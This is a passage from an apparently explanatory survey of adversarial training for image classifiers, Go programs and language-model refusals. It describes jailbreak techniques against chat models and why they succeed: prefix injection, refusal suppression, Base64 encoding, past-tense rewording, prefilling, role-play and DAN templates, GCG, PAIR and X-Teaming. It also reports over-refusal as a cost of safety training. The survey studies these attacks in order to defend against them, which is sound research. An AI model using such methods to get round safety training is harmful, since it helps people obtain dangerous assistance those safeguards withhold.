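| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Tougher training helped against every attack until the limit reached about 4. Beyond that, the network kept improving against the attack it trained on but got worse against the others, so a developer who tested only on the training attack would have picked the wrong network. Limiting the overall size of the change worked better, with an average score of up to 50.7 on the other attacks. Training on both types at once took twice the computation and raised this score only to 50.9, so adding a second, fairly similar attack barely improved generalization.

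In a 2023 version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues used eight unfamiliar attacks and measured plain accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard network, averaged 1.6% without adversarial training, 10.0% after training on small changes to every pixel, and 13.9% after training with a limit on the overall change. Results in the last case varied widely by attack, with 39.7% accuracy against changes made in the JPEG image format but 0.3% against overlaid coloured polygons. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.1% to 56.1%.

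Kaufmann and colleagues also found that other approaches could match or exceed this. The best network they tested, DINOv2, was pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, without adversarial training. Its accuracy averaged 27.7% against the eight attacks and was 86.1% on unaltered images. DINOv2 is a different and more modern network than ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Combining approaches also helped on CIFAR-10, where adding varied, non-adversarial image alterations to adversarial training raised average accuracy against unfamiliar attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%.

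### Go programs

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, showed that it had a serious weakness. KataGo had learned mostly by self-play, which might be expected to expose weaknesses because its opponent improved whenever it did. The researchers trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. The attacker won 97% of games against the 2022 version, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

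The winning attack was "cyclic". The attacker gets KataGo to form a loop of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo misjudges whether the loop is safe and doesn't defend it in time. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, initially 0.08%, from hand-written positions resembling the attack. This defence is close to static training because it uses a saved set of positions, though the developer occasionally added new ones. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker.

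For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each round's attacker and kept beating the earlier ones.

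The third defence changed the program's network design instead of using adversarial training. Other Go programs shared the weakness, and KataGo's developer had suggested that their common design, which processes the board in local patches, might be the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a program that used a vision transformer instead, to see whether the weakness would disappear.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The results depend on how many positions the program examines before each move, because examining more makes it stronger. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

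| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with saved positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | New |
| KataGo with saved positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Cyclic |
| KataGo with saved positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Cyclic |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | Cyclic |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Cyclic |
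| KataGo after nine rounds, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Cyclic |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Cyclic |

Only one attack, the "gift" attack, was really new. In it, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The others were cyclic attacks that differed in the size and shape of the loop or the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a human player, and none makes the attack much harder to defend against. KataGo had trained on many examples of loops without learning the general lesson that a person can pick up from a short explanation.

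Nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker nearly always lost when KataGo searched more, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at that level of search. But the attackers still took much less computation to train than the defended program. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much, and the last attacker in the series used 26%.

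We can't tell from these results whether repeated rounds beat a saved set of positions, because the two versions of KataGo also differed in how much of their training involved attacks, and they faced different attackers. The results do show that an adaptive attacker can produce a very narrow range of attacks. All nine rounds produced cyclic attacks, so KataGo trained against little else. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many KataGo could train against. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection might still work, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. They suggest looking for faster ways to find varied attacks, or updating the program while it is under attack.

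### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried adversarial training on ordinary language. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model read three sentences of a story and write the next one, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A second model, the filter, estimated the chance that a sentence broke this rule and rejected it if the estimate was above about 0.2%.

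The first version of the filter trained on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction. Ziegler and colleagues then added examples that had fooled the filter, in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, many of them successful attacks.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased successful attacks, which produced 12,514 more examples.
3. Contractors wrote another 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the filter's estimate.

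Partway through the first and third stages, the researchers retrained the filter and had the contractors attack the new version. At each stage, they removed one ordinary example for each example they added, so the first and last filters trained on the same amount of data. This makes the study a fairly clean comparison between training on a fixed dataset and training on successful attacks.

| Measure | First filter | Last filter |
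|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test examples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The two filters were indistinguishable on ordinary examples, but contractors took about twice as long to beat the last one. The test on ordinary examples was too small to detect a halving of the error rate, which would have meant one missed injury instead of two.

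Some of the protection carried over between methods of attack. Filters trained only on the handwritten and paraphrased examples took longer to beat with the tool. But all three methods came from the same contractors working on the same task, so they differed less than pixel changes differ from polygons.

The failures that contractors found also became milder. In a sample of ten failures of the first filter, the worst was a line of dialogue revealing that a character had lost a hand. For the last filter, the worst only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures, partly because they searched differently. The time to find a failure therefore depends on the attacker as well as the filter.

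In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler explains that Redwood originally aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell. Doubling the attackers' time fell far short of that goal. Ziegler writes that the team did not continue the project mainly because they expected to learn faster from simpler toy problems.

### What carries over to language models

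The earlier finding that applies most directly to language models is that attackers adapt. KataGo's perfect record against the original attacker was poor evidence of how it would do against the next one. The near-zero attack success rates of some language-model defences were similarly poor evidence, as Nasr and colleagues later broke those defences.

Attackers of image classifiers must keep their changes within ε, and attackers of Go programs can only make legal moves, but there is no equally precise natural limit on the many ways of wording a harmful request.

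Failures are also harder to label in chat models. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, and the rules of Go determine who won. Redwood chose injuries because they seemed easy to recognize, but still needed a third person to settle disagreements between labellers. It is often harder to decide whether a chat model's answer gives meaningful help with a crime.

Caution is also a bigger drawback in a chat model. A Go program loses nothing by defending a loop that needs defending, and Redwood's filter could reject a quarter of harmless sentences because the story model could write another. A chat model that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

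Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be unusually easy to achieve in Go, so it will probably be harder in less tidy settings. But language models may have an advantage over KataGo, which learned from games of Go and apparently never learned a general concept of a loop. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about fraud, weapons and deception before their safety training starts, and DINOv2's results make it plausible that broad pretraining helps with unfamiliar attacks. The Go results are therefore good evidence that an adaptive attacker can find gaps left by repeated training, but the win rates probably don't transfer to language models.

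## How refusal training on fixed prompts fares outside them

Static refusal training usually works on direct harmful requests, but small changes in wording or format can defeat it. Better training data and training targets help a good deal, and one static method has held up well against an attacker that adapted to it.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why jailbreaks work, proposed two explanations that researchers still use.

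One reason refusal training can fail on new prompts is that a model's objectives compete. Developers train a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. In prefix injection, for example, the prompt tells the model to start its answer with a phrase such as "Absolutely!" The instruction looks harmless, and training has penalized the model for refusing harmless instructions. Refusal suppression similarly tells the model not to use the phrases it normally refuses with.

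The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. For example, a model may learn in pretraining to read Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. If its safety training included only plain requests, it may decode a harmful request written in Base64 and answer it. The failure of chat-only safety training in agents, mentioned earlier, fits this pattern.

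*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training tends to overfit because it uses relatively little data. The evidence it reports comes from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time. Tramèr and Boneh saw something similar when they combined two kinds of change to an image.

If mismatched generalization is the main problem, more varied training data should help. Competing objectives could cause trouble even with very varied data.

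### Asking in the past tense

A change as small as putting a request in the past tense can defeat refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned requests like "How to make a Molotov cocktail?" into "How did people make a Molotov cocktail?" They took 100 harmful requests, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one 20 times, and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one of the 20 answers harmful. The attack did not adapt to the target's earlier answers.

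| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The number of tries explains only part of this, because a single past-tense attempt worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The results also depend on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the past-tense success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

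An older attack, GCG suffixes that other researchers had optimized on a different model, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, as scored by the Llama judge. Developers had apparently defended GPT-4o against this known attack without making it more robust to a new one.

Most of these models had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. R2D2 is the exception. Its developers trained it adversarially against GCG, and it did worst. It also answered far more direct requests than the others, so the comparison isn't a fair test of adversarial training in general. But it shows that training against an adaptive attacker that uses one narrow method can leave a model vulnerable to requests reworded in a different tense.

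Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training often carries over to other languages, which makes its failure on tenses hard to predict. They found that the attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking or fraud, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suggest that the latter requests contain more telltale words, which would mean that the models rely partly on surface cues.

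Adding past-tense examples to the training data fixed the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, along with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They then tested it on the other 50 requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
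|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The protection extended to new past-tense requests, which is the most limited of the four kinds of generalization described earlier. The training also caused a lot of over-refusal, though the ordinary conversations in the mix weren't designed to teach the model which borderline requests to answer.

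### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusal training may also be narrow in what it changes. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that it mostly affects how a model starts its answer. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then tested the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue. The same opening reduced the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text how refusals usually continue, so safety training can do well on standard tests by teaching little more than the opening words.

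To see whether trained models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base versions, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. They measured the KL divergence

*D*( π_trained(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) )

which is larger the more the two models disagree about token *k*, given the prompt *x* and the harmful answer up to that point. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, in other words, a safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

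Attackers can exploit this by prefilling, or writing the first words of the model's answer. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Anyone who runs an open model can prefill answers, and in 2024 Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed it. GCG suffixes have a similar effect through the prompt alone, by making a compliant opening likely.

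Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how models learn to refuse. People who write training examples rarely write answers that begin with harmful help and then stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to always open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so the training has no harmful continuations to penalize.

Their remedy is still static training. They added examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, which often made models more robust to prefilling, adversarial suffixes and repeated sampling. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar improvement from training in stages. Compared with standard direct preference optimization, staged training made prefilling less effective and suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of an answer, averaged over three models.

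Models may also detect harm deep into an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserted it partway through answers. The model's activations at this marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly as the answer went on. Activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. This fits the finding in *HARC* that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

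### Models that refuse every direct request

A perfect score on direct requests can hide large differences between models. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models that each refused all 100 harmful requests in a standard benchmark when they always chose the most likely next token.

They then looked at other answers the models might have given. They followed up to two likely choices for each of the first eight tokens (at most 2⁸ = 256 openings per prompt) and added up the probability of the openings that a judge considered harmful. They did this for the direct requests and for the same requests inside 18 fixed jailbreak templates, such as stories and personas. For 30 of the requests, they also sampled 100 full answers to each template.

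| Model | Harmful probability, direct request | Harmful probability, worst template | Requests with any harmful sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

The last column is a very demanding measure because it allows 1,800 tries per request. If the tries were independent, a model that failed once in every 1,000 tries would fail at least once on about 83% of requests. The third column is more informative, and it shows that the Qwen models were very likely to start a harmful answer under their worst template.

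Responses to direct requests also poorly predicted which model would hold up under the templates. Mistral was about 50 times as likely as the Qwen models to start a harmful answer to a direct request, but it did somewhat better under the templates. Llama did best in both cases. The results show that even a careful measurement on plain requests can miss a serious weakness to well-known disguises. They don't show how the strongest current models would fare, because the models tested date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters.

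### Reasoning from written rules

Ordinary refusal training gives a model examples and leaves it to infer the rules behind them. In 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed deliberative alignment, which teaches the model written safety rules and trains it to reason about how they apply before it answers. In principle, this should help the model handle requests with unfamiliar wording, since a rule against helping people build weapons applies however they phrase the request.

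Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran their past-tense attack on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, whose training included reasoning about the company's usage policies. Its success rate rose from 2% to 78% for o1-preview and from 3% to 84% for o1-mini, again with 20 fixed rewordings per request. In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning typically mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about the past.

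These figures probably overstate the harm. The Llama judge put both models at 50%, and many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. For example, the model might explain how people write a certain kind of article without writing one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that reasoning made the o1 models' answers less informative without making the models refuse much more often.

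The o1 models therefore often recognized the possible harm but misjudged whether the rules allowed an answer. Clearer rules about historical questions might fix this misjudgment without adversarial training.

Deliberative alignment changes what a model learns from each prompt, but it doesn't determine which prompts the developer uses, which could be plain requests, saved jailbreaks or new attacks on the current model. If a model trained this way resists jailbreaks, its score alone isn't enough to tell whether the reasoning or the choice of prompts was responsible. To separate the two, the developer would need to train a second model on the same prompts without the rules.

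### Giving the same answer to a disguised request

Consistency training takes a model that refuses a direct harmful request and trains it to respond the same way when the request is disguised. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods, BCT and ACT, which Shah and colleagues later applied to prompt injections. In BCT, the model first answers the direct request *x* with *y*. Fine-tuning then makes *y* a more likely answer to the disguised request *x̃*, by minimizing −log π(*y* | *x̃*). ACT instead makes the model's internal activations on *x̃* more like those on *x*.

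Irpan and colleagues disguised harmful requests by using role-play, adding prefixes and suffixes, or hiding them in long lists of harmless requests. For each model, they kept between 830 and 1,330 examples in which the model refused the direct request but answered the disguised one. BCT reduced the share of attack prompts that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the ClearHarm test from 67.8% to 2.9%.

BCT also made the model more cautious. Averaged over two jailbreak tests, 5.7% of attacks still worked after BCT, and the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. After ACT, 38.1% of attacks worked and the model answered 88.3% of those requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce the over-refusal, but they left these out to compare the methods in isolation.

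The test attacks were all fixed and included both disguises used in training and new ones, so the averages don't show how well the training protected against the new ones.

Much of the improvement probably came from the data. Irpan and colleagues also trained models on disguised requests using direct preference optimization, or using refusals written by an older model. Both approaches made the models substantially safer. Direct preference optimization often reduced successful attacks by at least as much as BCT, but it reduced helpfulness more. All these methods used saved jailbreaks paired with better answers.

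Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, provide better evidence that the training target matters too. In BCT, the model learns to copy an answer saved before training. In their method, OPCT, the model writes new answers to the disguised request throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the direct request, scores each token of these answers. The training signal for token *t* is

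δₜ = log π(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎, *x̃*) − log π₀(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎, *x*)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure", which it had a 50% chance of doing, while the frozen copy would have done so with a probability of only 0.1%. Then δ is log(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2, and training makes "Sure" much less likely. The scoring covers the whole answer, so it can also correct mistakes that come after the opening words.

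Han and colleagues used both methods to train models on 100 harmful requests disguised with role-play and similar scenarios. They first tested the models on about 100 new requests, each with one saved disguise. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, and gave each attacker 40 tries at each of 83 new requests. The table shows the share of requests on which an attack worked at least once.

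| Model | Attack | No defence | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Fixed | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Adaptive | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Fixed | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Adaptive | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fixed | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Adaptive | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two methods looked about equally good against the fixed attacks, but differed clearly against the adaptive attacker on the Qwen models. BCT's perfect score on GPT-OSS-20B is misleading, because the training badly damaged that model. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8% after BCT, compared with 88.4% after OPCT. But OPCT also reduced Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the same problems, from 80.8% to 59.2%.

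OPCT's near-zero failure rates are some of the best evidence for static training, since the prompts stayed fixed and the test attacker adapted. There are still reasons for caution:

- The attacker used the same general style of role-play as the training prompts, and its examples came from the same collection. The requests were new, but the attack family was not.
- The attacker learned by comparing the scores of eight parallel attempts, and a refusal scored zero. Against a model that refuses all eight, it has almost nothing to learn from. A stronger search might have found failures that this one missed.
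- On the Qwen models, OPCT trained on eight answers per prompt and BCT on one, and OPCT made more passes over the data. Some of its advantage may come from the additional training.

Shah and colleagues' trained attacker nearly always got past BCT on Qwen3 8B with prompt injections. The tasks and attackers were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but consistency training evidently doesn't give the same protection everywhere.

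### Training on plain harmful requests alone

Consistency training still needs examples of disguised requests. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *AttentionSwitch* that a different method worked almost as well without them. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, and learns when to strengthen or weaken each one's output, depending on the prompt.

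The defence was trained on only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. The target answers came from the models' existing behaviour, with refusals for harmful prompts and normal answers for harmless ones. Five open models were then tested on 2,115 new harmful prompts, divided equally among plain requests and each of eight attack families. Without the defence, the models rejected an average of 71.2% of these prompts.

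| Harmful prompts used in training | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| GCG attacks | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| Equal mix of all three | 96.58% | 10.08% |

Training on plain requests did about as well as training on the mix, even though the plain requests included none of the attack families in the test. The models must already have been able to recognize many disguised requests as harmful, and a few plain examples were enough to make them refuse more consistently. Attack examples helped a little when they were all human-written jailbreaks, cutting the share of harmful prompts that got through from 3.56% to 1.68%.

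This result depended heavily on the training method. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the mix of 30 prompts rejected 96.14% of harmful prompts, but they gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of ordinary requests, compared with 97.68% for AttentionSwitch. Developers usually fine-tune on far more data, so the comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning at full scale.

All the attacks in the table above were fixed. Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and the rewriting attack PAIR directly against models defended with AttentionSwitch after training on plain requests only. The next table shows the results, averaged over the five models.

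| Attack | No defence | Defended, fixed attacks | Defended, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% rejected | 95.6% rejected | 88.9% rejected |
| PAIR | 48.9% rejected | 93.8% rejected | 81.5% rejected |

Adapting the attacks to the defended model raised their success rate from 5.3% to 14.8% across the two methods. The defence still helped considerably, so the gain from training on plain requests wasn't due only to weak tests. But Obidov and colleagues didn't run adaptive attacks on the version trained with the mix of attack families. The near tie between 96.44% and 96.58% therefore applies only to fixed attacks, and training on examples of attacks might help more against an attacker that adapts.

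## Controlled comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained versions of the same language model that differed mainly in the attacks they faced. Training against an attacker that learned generally protected the model better than training on fixed attacks, though not on every test. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the attacker adapting. The one study that isolates this found a real but fairly small effect, with most of the protection coming from the rest of the training.

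### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues call their self-play method Self-RedTeam. A single model takes turns attacking and defending, and both roles update the same parameters. A round has five steps:

1. As attacker, the model receives a plain "seed" prompt and an instruction to disguise it. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half are harmless but worded similarly, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
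2. The attacker reasons privately and writes a new version. A harmful seed should become harder to recognize, and a harmless one should start to look suspicious.
3. As defender, the model sees only the new version. It also reasons privately, then answers.
4. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the new prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high reward more likely in each role.

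The defender's main reward has two parts, a fixed amount *h* for harmlessness and a fixed amount *f* for refusing at the right times.

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +*h* + *f* |
| Harmful | Harmless answer that isn't a refusal | +*h* − *f* |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −*h* − *f* |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +*h* + *f* |
| Harmless | Refusal | +*h* − *f* |

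The attacker gets the opposite of the defender's reward, plus an extra reward for keeping the seed's intent, which stops it from winning by changing the request. The defender's reward is higher for a refusal than for a safe alternative, unlike the reward OpenAI used for GPT-5.

Only half of the 26,000 seeds go to the attacker. The defender receives the others unchanged, so it also practises on plain requests.

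The defender-only baseline applies the same reinforcement learning to a fixed set of prompts, with no attacker. Reinforcement learning alone made both models worse at ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues also trained versions of each on 30,000 ordinary examples with answers written by the original model.

### Self-play against fixed prompts

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model trained in the study. The three attack columns give the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, with one answer per prompt. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised with tactics from real chats. DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts tell the model to play a character without rules. The HarmBench test uses 1,500 saved attacks that 15 methods produced against other models.

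| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Disguised harmless prompts answered | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9 |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0 |
| Defender-only, with ordinary examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1 |

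Without the ordinary examples, self-play cut the remaining failures by roughly half or more on all three tests. When those examples were included, as a developer would want, the advantage shrank on WildJailbreak and disappeared on DAN.

The same pattern appears in the other models. The table below shows the results for all five, with ordinary examples included. The last model is a version of Llama whose refusals were deliberately removed. In each cell, the first figure is for defender-only training and the second is for self-play.

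| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 19.3% / 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 15.9% / 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 8.4% / 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | 13.7% / 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 43.2% / 24.0% | 45.2% / 39.6% | 26.0% / 22.1% |

Self-play did better than defender-only training on WildJailbreak with every model, but on DAN it did better with only one. The differences of a point or two probably mean little. For the last model, the WildJailbreak rate had a standard deviation of about 8 points across eight saved versions of the self-play model. After self-play, that model answered 80.6% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 89.4% after defender-only training, so some of its large improvement may come from refusing more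 prompts of every kind.

The versions without ordinary examples are better evidence that self-play generalizes. In those versions, self-play beat defender-only training on HarmBench with all five models and on DAN with four of the five.

Judged by training scores alone, the defender-only model would have looked better than the self-play defender. It quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its own training prompts, and its refusals were correct more often. Liu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the fixed prompts.

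Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two models timed. With ordinary examples, self-play took 15% longer on Qwen and about the same time on Llama.

### What the baseline leaves out

Liu and colleagues describe their baseline as training on static attacks, but their appendix suggests that its prompts were all plain. In the other versions, an attacker rewrites half the seed prompts, but the defender-only versions have no attacker. If so, only the self-play model practised on disguised requests. Training the baseline on a saved set of disguised requests might have closed much of the gap, even without an adaptive attacker. The self-play defender also trained on 50% more examples, because the attacker's rewrites added to the original prompts rather than replacing them.

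The seeds are plain requests from WildJailbreak, and the test with the largest gap uses disguised requests from the same dataset. The comparison is still fair because both versions trained on the same seeds. But WildJailbreak is a weak test of how either version would handle unfamiliar material, which is why the near ties on DAN matter.

All these tests use saved attacks. Liu and colleagues also ran PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming, which search for prompts that work on the specific model being tested. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by combining and mutating them. X-Teaming plans a conversation in which a series of innocent-looking questions leads up to the harmful one.

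| Attack on Qwen2.5 14B | No extra training | Self-play, with ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 76% | 66% |

The X-Teaming test used 50 harmful requests with ten plans for each, so the improvement was a drop from 38 successful requests to 33. The model had trained only on single messages, which may be why attacks over long conversations still succeeded so often. More importantly, the paper reports no defender-only results for these attacks in the main text or the appendices. We can therefore conclude that self-play helps against adaptive attackers, but not that it helps more than training on fixed prompts.

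Two other groups retested the self-play models and found smaller gains. Paulus and colleagues found that PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 45.0% to 37.2%, compared with 30.5% to 18.5% in the original paper. The DAN rate stayed at 36.3%. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WildJailbreak rate for the 14B model fell from 84.5% to 66.1%, about half the original improvement in percentage points. Both retests still found a benefit on most measures, but its size depends heavily on the test setup.

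### Whether a shared model makes a weak attacker

La Malfa and colleagues argue that a model can't attack itself very well when both roles share parameters. If *r* is the defender's reward, the combined update for a round is

*r* · ( ∇ log π(answer | attack) − ∇ log π(attack) )

When the defender resists an attack, *r* is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the failed attack less likely. When an attack works, *r* is negative, and the update makes the unsafe answer less likely and the successful attack more likely. Two separate models would receive the same training signals, but with shared parameters, every update to the defender also changes the attacker, and the two updates can interfere. La Malfa and colleagues expect the model to end up writing mostly attacks it can already resist.

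There is some evidence that self-play produces weak attackers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the Llama attacker refused about 25% of the requests to write an attack, so the defender's training or the model's original caution was evidently affecting the attacker role too. Qwen attackers almost never refused, but they may have been weak in other ways. La Malfa and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to self-play attackers and tried the resulting prompts on the original Qwen models. The prompts worked 18% of the time for the 3B model and 9% for the 7B model, compared with 35% and 24% for attackers trained with La Malfa and colleagues' own method.

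The method freezes the original model and trains two small sets of added parameters, one for each role. If a weak attacker were the main limit on self-play, this should have produced clearly better defenders. Only the smallest model improved clearly, with a WildJailbreak rate of 72.1%, compared with 88.5% for ordinary self-play (lower is better). Ordinary self-play did slightly better on that test for the 7B model (72.6% compared with 75.6%) and the 14B model (66.1% compared with 70.6%). The stronger attacker therefore didn't reliably produce a stronger defender, but the comparison doesn't isolate the attacker's effect, because the small sets of parameters may have limited what the defenders could learn.

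*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps the shared model but changes what it trains on. It adds a pool of past cases and favours those that were difficult or have rarely come up. This should make old attacks less likely to start working again after the attacker switches to new ones, but it is a different remedy from making the attacker stronger.

### Stopping the attacker from learning

Paulus and colleagues provide the cleanest test of adaptation with their AdvGame method. They train an attacker and a defender at the same time as separate models, partly because they think a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender. For each seed, the attacker writes two disguised versions and the defender answers each twice. A judge picks the better answer to each version for the defender to learn from, and the better attack for the attacker to learn from.

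In their control, the attacker learned to follow the required format but got no reward for successful jailbreaks. It still wrote new disguised requests throughout training, so the defender never faced a fixed list, but the attacker didn't get better at finding weaknesses. This separates the effect of adaptation from the effect of disguise, which Liu and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't do.

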